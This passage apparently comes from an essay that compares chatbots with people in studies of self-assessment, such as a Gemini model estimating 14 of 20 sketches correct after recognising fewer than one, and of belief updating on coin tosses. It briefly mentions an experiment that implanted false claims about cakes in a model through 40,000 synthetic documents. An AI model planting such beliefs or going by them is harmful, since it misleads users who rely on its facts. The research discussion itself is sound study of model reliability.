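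Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and recognizing sketches, and then to estimate how well they had done. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand. People's estimates generally improved afterward, but the models' often did not. One Gemini model recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had got about 14 right. The models are old, and a person notices the struggle to recognize a drawing in a way that a model may not. But the parity argument doesn't excuse this failure, because people generally did learn from doing the same tasks.

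Many of the experiments on models used a standard other than human performance. Li and colleagues compared models with an ideal observer in the coin study, and Slocum and colleagues compared implanted claims with a model's ordinary knowledge. These comparisons don't show how people would score. It would be easy to find out for the coins by showing some people a list of 64 tosses and others only the totals, giving everyone the same 16 new tosses, and seeing whose forecasts moved further. People might well give the list and the totals different weights too.

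The implanted-fact experiment would be practically impossible to repeat with people. The 40,000 documents about cakes came to about 20 million tokens, or perhaps 15 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours to finish them, and during that time she could check the claims with a baker.
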